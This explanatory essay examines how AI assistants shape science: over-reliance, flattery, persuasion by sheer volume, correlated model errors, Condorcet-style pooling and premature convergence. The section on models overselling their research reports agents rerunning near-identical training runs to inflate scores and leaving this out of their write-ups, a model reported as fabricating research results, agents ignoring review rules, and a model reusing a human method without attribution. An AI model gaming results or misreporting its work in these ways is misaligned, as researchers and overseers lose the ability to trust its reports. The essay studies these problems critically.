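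Probability counted most. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for a point of feasibility and 0.12 for a point of novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity raised willingness by 0.13 points even when the three quality ratings were the same, so a slight resemblance was worth about as much as a whole point of novelty. Resemblance also affected the ratings themselves. The same increase of 0.1 went with 0.34 points more probability, 0.23 more feasibility and 0.32 less novelty. The combined effect on willingness is roughly

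0.13 + (0.34 × 0.31) + (0.23 × 0.13) − (0.32 × 0.12) ≈ 0.23

These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes. Scientists know their own subject best, and a hypothesis close to that subject may look probable to them because it is probable. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the survey shows what scientists find attractive but not how often they are right.

The two preferences probably have opposite effects on a community. Preferring familiar ideas keeps the forage specialist on forage and the mite specialist on mites, which preserves variety, while preferring probable ideas draws both toward mites. Scientists with more citations were slightly less willing to adopt the AI hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses lower in quality.

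Language models also seem to be unreliable judges of untested ideas. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating scale as the scientists. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement, partly because the models rated nearly everything a little above the middle. They did better when asked to choose between two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientist in 53% to 61% of pairs. That is close to the 61% rate at which human conference reviewers agree with one another. However, the models' choices were unstable when the question was reworded without changing its meaning.

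Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. In biology and social science, it correctly predicted 62% to 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. Because such a model learns what scientists like, developers who used it to select ideas would get more appealing ones. Those ideas would be better only if scientists' tastes are a good guide to what works, and the Stanford results give some reason to doubt that.

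### How people respond when an assistant is wrong

Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy warrants. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on it. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics, probability and logic, discussed five of them with an adviser and then answered again. Some AI assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, which was not a reliable difference.

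The questions were hard enough that people in a pretest did no better than guessing, so participants had little to go on, as is the case with many open research questions. Participants tended to trust the assistant from the start and lost that trust only when they saw it make mistakes. In the fourth experiment, which included feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These participants got feedback within minutes, but bee researchers who follow a wrong suggestion may have to wait several summers for it.

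An assistant's answer can also keep people from recognizing that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in a cartoon, because the language model used in the study almost always got such details wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying people for correct answers and fining them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still did worse than people without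 it.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model would get wrong, and more advanced models often answered them correctly. The experiments therefore measure how people react to a wrong answer, but not how often they would encounter one. The reaction is still worrying for research, where "nobody knows yet" is often the right answer and a reason to keep considering several hypotheses.

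People can also trust AI too little. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, but participants made the right choice only 62% to 67% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. They would have done better by always following it. The better presentations led people to follow the advice more often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Greater suspicion would probably have made these participants' results worse, because they had no way to know when to be suspicious.

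### Flattery and sheer volume

Flattery seems to make assistants' answers more convincing whether or not they are correct. Of the tactics Jones and colleagues examined, flattering the participant was most closely associated with success. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best.

Flattery, broadly defined, includes agreeing with whatever the user already thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this tendency increased people's confidence. For a researcher, helpful answers may be more dangerous than compliments. Someone who asks for evidence that mites are killing the bees and receives five good studies will naturally become more certain, even though a request for supporting evidence would have turned up some studies for almost any well-researched cause.

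The other feature is volume. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI shifted people's opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising money for a charity.

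Most of this advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims AI can fit into a conversation. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters', and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners hardly noticed false claims, since the share of claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

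The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, whereas a bee researcher's assistant is only answering a question. But its answer will also contain a dozen facts about mites, more than a colleague could recall in a casual chat. The effects on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but by then the bee researcher may have written the grant application.

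### Models that oversell their own research

Assistants now carry out research as well as suggest it, and their reports can mislead in the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent an AI training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Each could use 3,000 hours on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

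The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a good score. The records of their reasoning show that they recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports gave detailed descriptions of methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reader could have checked every sentence, found little wrong and still believed that the models had discovered something.

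The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher, largely because it seems to have learned the human method from its training data. It based its own method partly on the human one, without attribution.

This was a single task, but there are other signs of the problem. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges instances of the model "fabricating research results". The agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* ignored explicit rules about how often to have AI tools review their work.

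Readers often lack the means to check whether a plausible idea is good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. The developers of 83% of them had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking whether an idea was new.

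### The argument about "slop"

Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, uses "slop" to mean AI output that convinces people without being right, and argues that it could do serious damage. Demski thinks that current training makes models convincing faster than it makes them truthful. In Demski's example, a future model proposes inadequate but extremely convincing measures for keeping advanced AI safe, and these become the field's standard approach. The field then ignores anyone who publishes a better idea, and developers build ever more powerful systems because they believe the problem is under control. When a whole field consults the same model, one bad idea can mislead everyone rather than a few colleagues.

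Commenters objected that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well. Demski's example requires a model good enough to help developers build more powerful systems, but bad enough that its safety ideas fail. They argued that its ideas for improving AI should also sound good and fail, so it would bring little progress and therefore little danger. A commenter added that it doesn't take a superhumanly convincing model to make people wrongly believe they have solved a hard problem, since ordinary human arguments already do.

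Demski replied that people discover some mistakes much sooner than others. Developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement has an immediate benefit and discard it if it doesn't, so a model can make many bad suggestions without doing much harm. Long-term effects are harder to check, and changes that only seem to work cause trouble later. Demski had watched a programmer call a new coding tool magic after a few simple trials and then lose enthusiasm over the next few hours. The fear is that other tools' faults will take months or years to show.

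The disagreement is about whether a model can be strong where people can check its work quickly and weak where they can't. Epoch AI's test partly supports both sides. The models oversold their work, and their methods improved AI training only slightly or not at all, as the commenters would expect. But the researchers could see how little the methods did because they had a benchmark and a human result for comparison, and there is no such test for a weak safety argument. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support Demski's reply on a small scale, since the assistant that was always wrong lost most of its influence only when people saw the correct answers.

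AI's recent successes in mathematics, where proofs can be checked, also fit Demski's reply. They show that a model can be excellent where checking is reliable, and Demski expects people to assume that it is equally good elsewhere. Suppose an AI assistant repairs a bee researcher's statistics program in seconds. The researcher can run the program and see that it works. But if the assistant just as confidently advises the researcher to study mites, there is no quick way to test that advice.

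## Why agreement among people who use the same AI is weak evidence

When nobody can test an idea quickly, people judge it by how many others believe it. This is pooling, the third of the five steps. A funder deciding how much weight to give the agreement of the 71 bee researchers working on mites needs to know how they came to agree.

### The jury theorem and its independence condition

The classic argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, each person has the same chance above 50% of being right, and the votes are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches 100%. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78% of the time,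 and the majority in a group of 13 is right 94% of the time.

Here, Ann's and Bob's votes are independent if someone who already knew the correct answer would learn nothing about Bob's vote from seeing Ann's. Two researchers who have never met violate this condition if the same article misleads them both.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, examines a standard model of outside influence on voters, in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgment. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². If people copy the same, equally accurate AI assistant half the time, the correlation between any two of their votes is therefore 0.25.

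The theorem's guarantee fails with much less copying than that. Suppose the members of a very large group are right 70% of the time on their own, but a share π of them copies the leader. When the leader is wrong, the share voting correctly is 0.7 × (1 − π), which is a majority only if π is below about 29%. Above that level, the majority always sides with the leader, so a majority vote among thousands of people is right exactly as often as the leader is. The correlation between votes at this threshold is only about 0.08.

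### The effective number of opinions

Many questions call for an estimate, such as the share of colony losses that mites cause. If *n* people each make an estimate, their errors have variance σ², and any two errors have correlation *r*, then the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

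*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

This *m*, the effective number of opinions, is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. With a correlation *r* of 0.3, *m* is about 3.3 for 100 people and still about 3.3 for 1,000, because it cannot exceed 1/*r*.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
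| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a weak correlation makes a large crowd worth far fewer opinions than it has members, whether or not AI is the cause.

Five colleagues, each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, all say that mites are the main cause of the losses. A listener starts out thinking the odds are even. Each colleague is four times as likely to say "mites" if it is true as if it is false, so each independent answer multiplies the odds by 4, and five bring them to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But if all five are repeating the answer of one model that is also right 80% of the time, the listener has heard only one opinion, and the odds are 4 to 1. The chance that the colleagues are wrong is then one in five instead of about one in a thousand.

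Partial copying falls in between. If each colleague copies the model half of the time, their agreement gives odds of about 30 to 1. The formula for averages also gives a close estimate here. The five colleagues count as 2.5 opinions, so the estimate is 4 to the power of 2.5, or 32 to 1.

### How alike the models' errors are

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so people gain less from using different assistants than they would if the mistakes differed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten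 options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though there is no publicly stated link between them.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, probably to people as well, so we should expect more matching errors than random picking would produce. It is more worrying that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as sharing a mistake. Still, a community can't assume that its members' errors will become more independent as assistants improve.

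*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to AI models. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

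Using models from different companies helped little. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest, with a correlation of 0.60. Telling the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Reasoning models seem to suggest more varied hypotheses than chat models, but Kohli's result suggests that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make errors more varied.

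The test may exaggerate the problem. Kohli chose many items on which the human readers disagreed, so the majority's answer was not always clearly right. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were contradictions that most readers did not see, perhaps partly because the models and the readers use the word "contradiction" differently. Panels of ten human readers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 opinions, but Kohli drew them from the same readers whose majority defined the correct answer, which gave them an advantage.

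*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Errors by openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. This corresponds to roughly 0.4 on Kohli's scale, so the two studies agree well. When Li and Hai asked one model the same question several times, the correlation was close to 1, and a majority of three such answers was hardly better than a single answer.

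They also give a formula for the error rate of an unlimited number of equally accurate models that vote by majority:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

Here *p* is one model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation on their scale, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model.

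These correlations are all between AI models, and people don't simply pass on what a model tells them. The opinion-leader model gives a rough idea of the difference this makes for 100 people who are as accurate as their assistants and whose own judgments are independent. If they all follow the same assistant half of the time, they are worth about 3.9 independent opinions. If each follows a different assistant half of the time, and the assistants' errors have a correlation of 0.39, they are worth about 9.4. If they follow those different assistants 80% of the time, they are again worth about 3.9. How often people defer to an assistant can therefore matter as much as whether they all use the same one.

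People's judgments are correlated even without AI, since they read many of the same papers. If an assistant's mistakes differ from theirs, light use of it could make their errors less correlated.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Many people treat related pieces of information as if they were independent, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Shared errors do more damage as a result, because these people don't discount agreement that comes from a common source.

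*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for better guesses. Four computers produced equally reliable estimates. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw the four estimates. A second group saw the first computer's 12 and the averages of that 12 with each of the other estimates (10.5, 11 and 6). The second group had the same information, because they could work out the other estimates from the averages. For example, 10.5 can only be the average of 12 and 9. But a person who averages the four messages gets 9.88, because the first computer's estimate is included in all of them.

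Enke and Zimmermann explained the whole process to participants and required everyone to pass a test on it before starting. Even so, their appendix reports a median of 0.68 in the second group, on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. Most people either corrected almost perfectly or hardly at all. Higher pay made almost no difference.

People can avoid this mistake, at least in a laboratory. Neglect nearly vanished when participants had only two messages to consider, and most people answered correctly after working with both versions of the task. They could do the arithmetic but often didn't notice that they needed to. The bee researchers' funder is in a harder position, because nobody has told the funder which of the 71 researchers consulted an assistant.

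A person can also make this mistake alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both rest partly on the same evidence. The AI then adds less information than it appears to, and the person counts the shared evidence twice. A researcher who favors mites after reading the standard papers may feel confirmed when an assistant trained on those papers gives the same answer.

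### When there is too little disagreement

More agreement can even be a reason for less confidence, a result known as the paradox of unanimity. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a police line-up. In earlier experiments, witnesses picked a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% of the time. The paper also assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

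If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when three witnesses all choose the suspect. It falls to about 59% with ten unanimous witnesses and about 52% with 13. Thirteen unreliable witnesses would almost never all agree in a fair line-up, so their agreement is mostly evidence of bias. The Sanhedrin, a court in ancient Judea, had a rule that fits this reasoning. If its judges unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, the defendant went free.

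For the five colleagues, a shared assistant is the equivalent of a biased line-up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all repeated one model's answer and a 90% chance that they judged independently, and that the model and the colleagues are each right 80% of the time. Their agreement then gives odds of about 18 to 1 that they are right, far below the 1,024 to 1 if they had certainly judged independently. The odds would be 21 to 1 with four colleagues but only 9 to 1 with ten, and they keep falling toward 4 to 1 as more people agree. None of this applies to easy questions. If each colleague were right 99% of the time, five matching answers would be no surprise.

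Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how much disagreement to expect from good, independent advisers. They call a panel split if at least two advisers are on each side. For *K* advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the chance of a split is

1 − *q*^(*K*−1) × (*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1) × (*Kq* + *p*)

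Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time split on about 61% of questions, even though their majority is almost never wrong. Fourteen who are each right 70% of the time split on about 95%. A panel that splits much less often than independent advisers would has what Sasahara and colleagues call a dissent deficit, which may be a sign that its members are not independent. In their simulations of 14 advisers, a correlation of 0.5 cut the rate of splits from 95% to 63%. It also raised the chance that all 14 were wrong together from one in twenty million to about one in 66.

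The nine models in Kohli's panel disagreed far too little by this standard. Each was right about 68% of the time. If every item had been equally hard and the models' errors independent, all nine would have been right on about 3% of items, but they were all right on 29%.

But the questions were not equally hard, which is the main weakness of the test. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 fully independent advisers who are right 51% of the time on half of the questions and 89% on the other half. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but they split on only 73% of questions. Some kinds of correlation don't reduce splits at all. A community can use the test on questions whose difficulty it knows, but for most open research questions it can only guess how much disagreement to expect.

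### More studies with the same bias

A field can also pool studies, and many studies that rely on similar AI systems can share an error. Bao and colleagues explore this in a simulation. Each study measures the size of some effect and reports the true size plus a shared bias plus noise. If a field averages *n* studies of the same question, its expected squared error is

*B*² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

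where *B* is the shared bias, σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the correlation between different studies' noise. AI use lets the field do more studies, which shrinks only the last term. At a correlation of 0.2, a million studies are worth five independent ones, and even those five would leave the bias untouched.

In the simulation, σ is 1. Full AI use raises the number of studies per question from 3 to 30, but it raises the correlation from 0.01 to 0.20 and adds a shared bias of 0.1. The table applies the formula to these values and to a mature field with ten times as many studies at each level of AI use.

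| Expected squared error | No AI | Full AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Young field | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Mature field | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The young field gains because it had too few studies to average out the noise. The mature field had already averaged out most of its noise, so it gains almost nothing from extra studies and takes on the shared errors. If this is right, AI could do the most damage on questions that researchers had nearly settled.

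Bao and colleagues also assume that AI makes null results, which show no effect, more likely to go unpublished. Leaving them out raises the average published effect, especially when the true effect is small. The simulation scores a field's knowledge as 1 minus its squared error. A field that relies fully on AI scores 0.76 if it publishes every null result and 0.47 if it suppresses 98% of them. By the same formulas, a young field without AI would score about 0.66 if it published everything and about 0.50 at the 90% suppression rate that Bao and colleagues assume for human research. Whether full AI use is better or worse than none therefore depends on how many null results go unpublished. In the simulation, a mixture of human and AI work scores higher than either alone.

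The simulation shows harm to mature fields mainly because it assumes a correlation of 0.01 without AI and 0.20 with it. The 0.01 seems very low for human research, since scientists share methods, training and favorite theories. If the correlation were 0.20 without AI as well, the mature field's squared error would be 0.23 without AI and 0.21 with it, so the harm would disappear. The simulation also leaves out that AI could make individual studies more accurate or help researchers discover a bias they all share. Bao and colleagues call the simulation an existence proof, meaning that it shows the harm can happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

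### When one shared source is better than many separate ones

A community can still do well by relying on one source if that source is accurate enough. For yes-or-no questions, the source must be right more often than a majority vote of independent people. The table gives the accuracy of that vote, calculated using the jury theorem.

| Each person's accuracy | 5 people | 13 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|---|
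| 55% | 59% | 64% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 77% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A source that is right 90% of the time is right more often than the majority vote of a hundred people who judge independently and are each only slightly better than chance. If each person is right 70% of the time, the source is still right more often than a majority vote of five people, but less often than a majority vote of 13.

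These figures overstate the value of a crowd, because real people's errors are correlated. When people estimate a quantity and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a crowd of any size is worth at most 3.3 people with independent errors. An unbiased source therefore beats every such crowd if its typical error is less than about 55% of one person's. Good assistants may well meet that standard on many factual questions. Kohli also found that the best single model did as well as the panel of nine on one set of sentences and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. But identifying the best model required knowing the correct answers.

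Even when copying is the best policy, the copies add no evidence. If a source is right 95% of the time, the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1 whether seven people repeat it or 71. Copying also discards what people know. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time and five independent people are each right 70% of the time. A listener who follows the source unless at least four of the five disagree will be right about 92.5% of the time. This improvement over the source alone is possible only if the five form their opinions before they hear the source's.

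The argument for relying on a single good source is weakest when everyone relies on the same one. AI makes it cheap for one provider to serve a huge number of people, so people may rely on fewer providers, and products with different names may run on the same few models. AI tools built to help people find the truth could then make them more likely to share the same errors across many subjects at once. Someone who accepts only the most accurate sources will have no way to discover the mistakes those sources share. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add context to posts, depends on users who don't all think alike.

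This is a prediction, and the right comparison is with a world where people already shared sources. Newspapers that rely on the same press agency also repeat the same errors, and readers who see a story in four of them may treat it as four independent reports.

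## How a community can settle on one approach too early

Search, the fourth of the five steps, can go wrong even when nobody believes anything false. Suppose the 71 bee researchers who study mites correctly find that mites cause a fifth of the colony losses. If poor forage causes half of the losses, the field has hardly looked at the main cause, and more accurate answers about mites wouldn't change that.

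Transient diversity is the range of approaches a community pursues while it is still searching for an answer. It should end at some point, since a field that has found the main cause of a problem gains little from testing other candidates. Premature convergence is when this diversity ends too soon, which can happen with or without AI.

### Four researchers and two treatments

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), shows how sharing results can end a search too soon. In his example, four medical researchers are choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think best, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each test had a 40% chance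 of giving that result if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. Once the results are shared, all four researchers think the new treatment is probably worse, so no one continues to test it.

Each bad result therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. All four now prefer the old treatment, and they learn nothing about the new one by continuing to work on the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have fallen to about 56%, and they would have run another test.

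Unlike people in an information cascade, these researchers share all their evidence and reason correctly from it, and they stop searching because they share it.

Zollman then simulated small groups, running each simulation 10,000 times. In some groups, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbors' results. A third kind of group added a central member linked to everyone in the ring. The plain ring found the better treatment most often. The fully connected group found it least often but was much faster. Among all possible networks of six people, four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed their approach in the fully connected group as in the most reliable one.

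Medicine has a well-known example. A 1954 study of stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living there, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. That was sensible given the study's size, but the study had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 30 years later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

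An assistant that reads every new paper and summarizes it for anyone who asks would probably act like the central member of the ring. It would spread both good and bad results faster and to more people at once.

### How often more communication does harm

Zollman's effect is fairly fragile. His simulations gave the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, which makes them very hard to tell apart. For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the model with other values. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

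Larger groups also had little to gain from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the fully connected group settled on the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the fully connected group needed 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977, and few fields would wait about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The effect was strongest when the two options were nearly equal, the group was small and each researcher collected little data per round. Bee research might meet the last two conditions, because a round of fieldwork takes a summer. It meets the first only if the causes matter about equally. If forage matters far more than mites, a few good studies should reveal that.

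Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that restricting communication is an odd remedy, because it would keep data from researchers exactly when data are scarce. They prefer stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing an option that looks worse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), fully connected groups did better than rings when their members explored enough. Rosenstock and colleagues consider the need for transient diversity much more robust, since it holds in all the models they discuss. If they are right, an assistant that spreads results quickly is not much of a danger in itself, but one that persuades the last few forage researchers to switch to mites is more worrying.

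The researchers in these two models have no desire to agree with each other. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds one by rewarding researchers for doing what their neighbors do. This generally made an accurate consensus less likely, and some groups split permanently into two camps. The paper's historical example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked at a Vienna maternity clinic where about 10% of patients died of childbed fever, compared with 3% to 4% at the clinic next door. Deaths plummeted when Semmelweis made the student doctors wash their hands, but other physicians rejected the practice. The difference was so large that unlucky data can hardly explain the rejection. Social pressure may therefore make a community settle too early even on questions that the evidence could easily answer.

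### When choices depend on one another

The researchers in Zollman's model can switch treatments without changing anything else. A real project combines many choices, and one that improves a particular project may ruin another. Researchers often study this with the NK landscape, a model that comes from evolutionary biology. A project consists of *N* yes-or-no choices. Each choice earns a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the choice itself and on *K* others, and the project's value is the average of the *N* scores:

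*f*(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ φᵢ(*d*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the *i*-th choice, *S*ᵢ is the settings of the *K* choices that affect it, and φᵢ is its score. If *K* is 0, a team can improve each choice separately and will end up with the best project. As *K* grows, the landscape gets more "peaks", projects that no single change can improve.

This example, with invented scores, shows how a team can get stuck. A team of bee researchers must decide whether to study mites or forage, whether to use a test apiary or working farms, and whether to run the study for one summer or four. Each choice affects the scores of the other two, so *N* is 3 and *K* is 2.

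| Project | Topic score | Site score | Duration score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mites, apiary, one summer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Forage, apiary, one summer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Mites, farms, one summer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mites, apiary, four summers | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Forage, farms, one summer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Forage, apiary, four summers | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
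| Mites, farms, four summers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Forage, farms, four summers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A team that studies mites at the apiary for one summer has a project worth 0.6. Switching to forage lowers the value to 0.3, because one summer at one site reveals little about forage. Either moving to farms or staying for four summers lowers it to 0.5. Making any two of these changes also leaves the value below 0.6, but making all three raises it to 0.9. A team that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6, and every change it tries will seem to confirm that it chose well.

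Teams that start elsewhere can get further. A team that studies mites on farms for four summers has a worse project, worth 0.5, but is one change away from the best project, worth 0.9. If a team starts with a random project, tries single changes in random order and keeps each improvement, it has a 5 in 12 chance of reaching the best project. If ten such teams work separately, the chance that at least one reaches it is 99.5%. If all ten begin by copying the most valuable of their starting projects, the chance drops to about 76%, because they will usually all copy the mite study worth 0.6 unless one of them started with the best project.

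In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups of people who copy more successful colleagues. On complex problems, groups that shared information faster did better at first but worse in the long run.

The effect of a group's connections also depends on how its members use them. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which people can copy one another or work together to find solutions they would otherwise have missed. Poorly connected groups did better when members mostly copied, and well-connected groups did better when they mostly collaborated. Highly connected groups could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. A researcher who asks an AI assistant where to start and follows the answer is copying, while one who argues with it about ten years of field notes may be closer to collaborating.

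### A simulation of uniform advice

Fazelpour and colleagues add an AI system to this kind of landscape. In their main results, 100 scientists work on projects with 20 choices each, which allows more than a million combinations, and each choice's score depends on nine others. The AI can help with ten of the choices, such as how to analyze data or predict a chemical's properties, but not with the other ten, which might include how to run an animal study or how to get patients to take a drug as prescribed.

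Each scientist starts with a random project and has a specialty, a random set of 5, 10 or 15 choices that they can change without help. In every round, a scientist does one of three things:

1. With a probability of 10%, they look at the scientists they know and consider copying the most successful one's whole project.
2. If they don't do that, they may ask the AI, which recommends the ten AI-related choices of whoever in the community is currently doing best. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often this happens, from 12.5% to 87.5% of the remaining rounds.
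3. Otherwise, they try changing one random choice in their specialty.

Scientists adopt a change only if it improves their own project, but a failed attempt still uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those from communities without AI.

The outcome depended on how separable the two halves of the problem were. Each choice's score depends on that choice and nine others. When on average at least eight of these ten choices were in the same half, communities with AI could end up with reliably better projects, especially if they used it at low to moderate rates. The benefit shrank as use increased. When seven or fewer were in the same half, AI brought negligible benefits at best, and heavy use left communities worse off than they would have been without it.

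The bee table shows why. Suppose an AI advises on site and duration but not on topic, and the best current project is the mite study worth 0.6. The AI then advises every team to use the apiary for one summer. A team studying forage on farms for one summer rejects this advice because it would lower the project's value from 0.4 to 0.3, and the team has wasted a round. The team studying mites on farms for four summers accepts because the change raises its project's value from 0.5 to 0.6, but it is now three changes away from the best possible project instead of one.

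Fazelpour and colleagues identify both processes in their simulation. AI use also reduced the community's transient diversity by 25% on average. To measure diversity, they counted the choices on which each pair of scientists differed and added up the average over all rounds. The loss was largest on highly separable problems, where AI helped the most, so a drop in diversity doesn't by itself show that a community is worse off.

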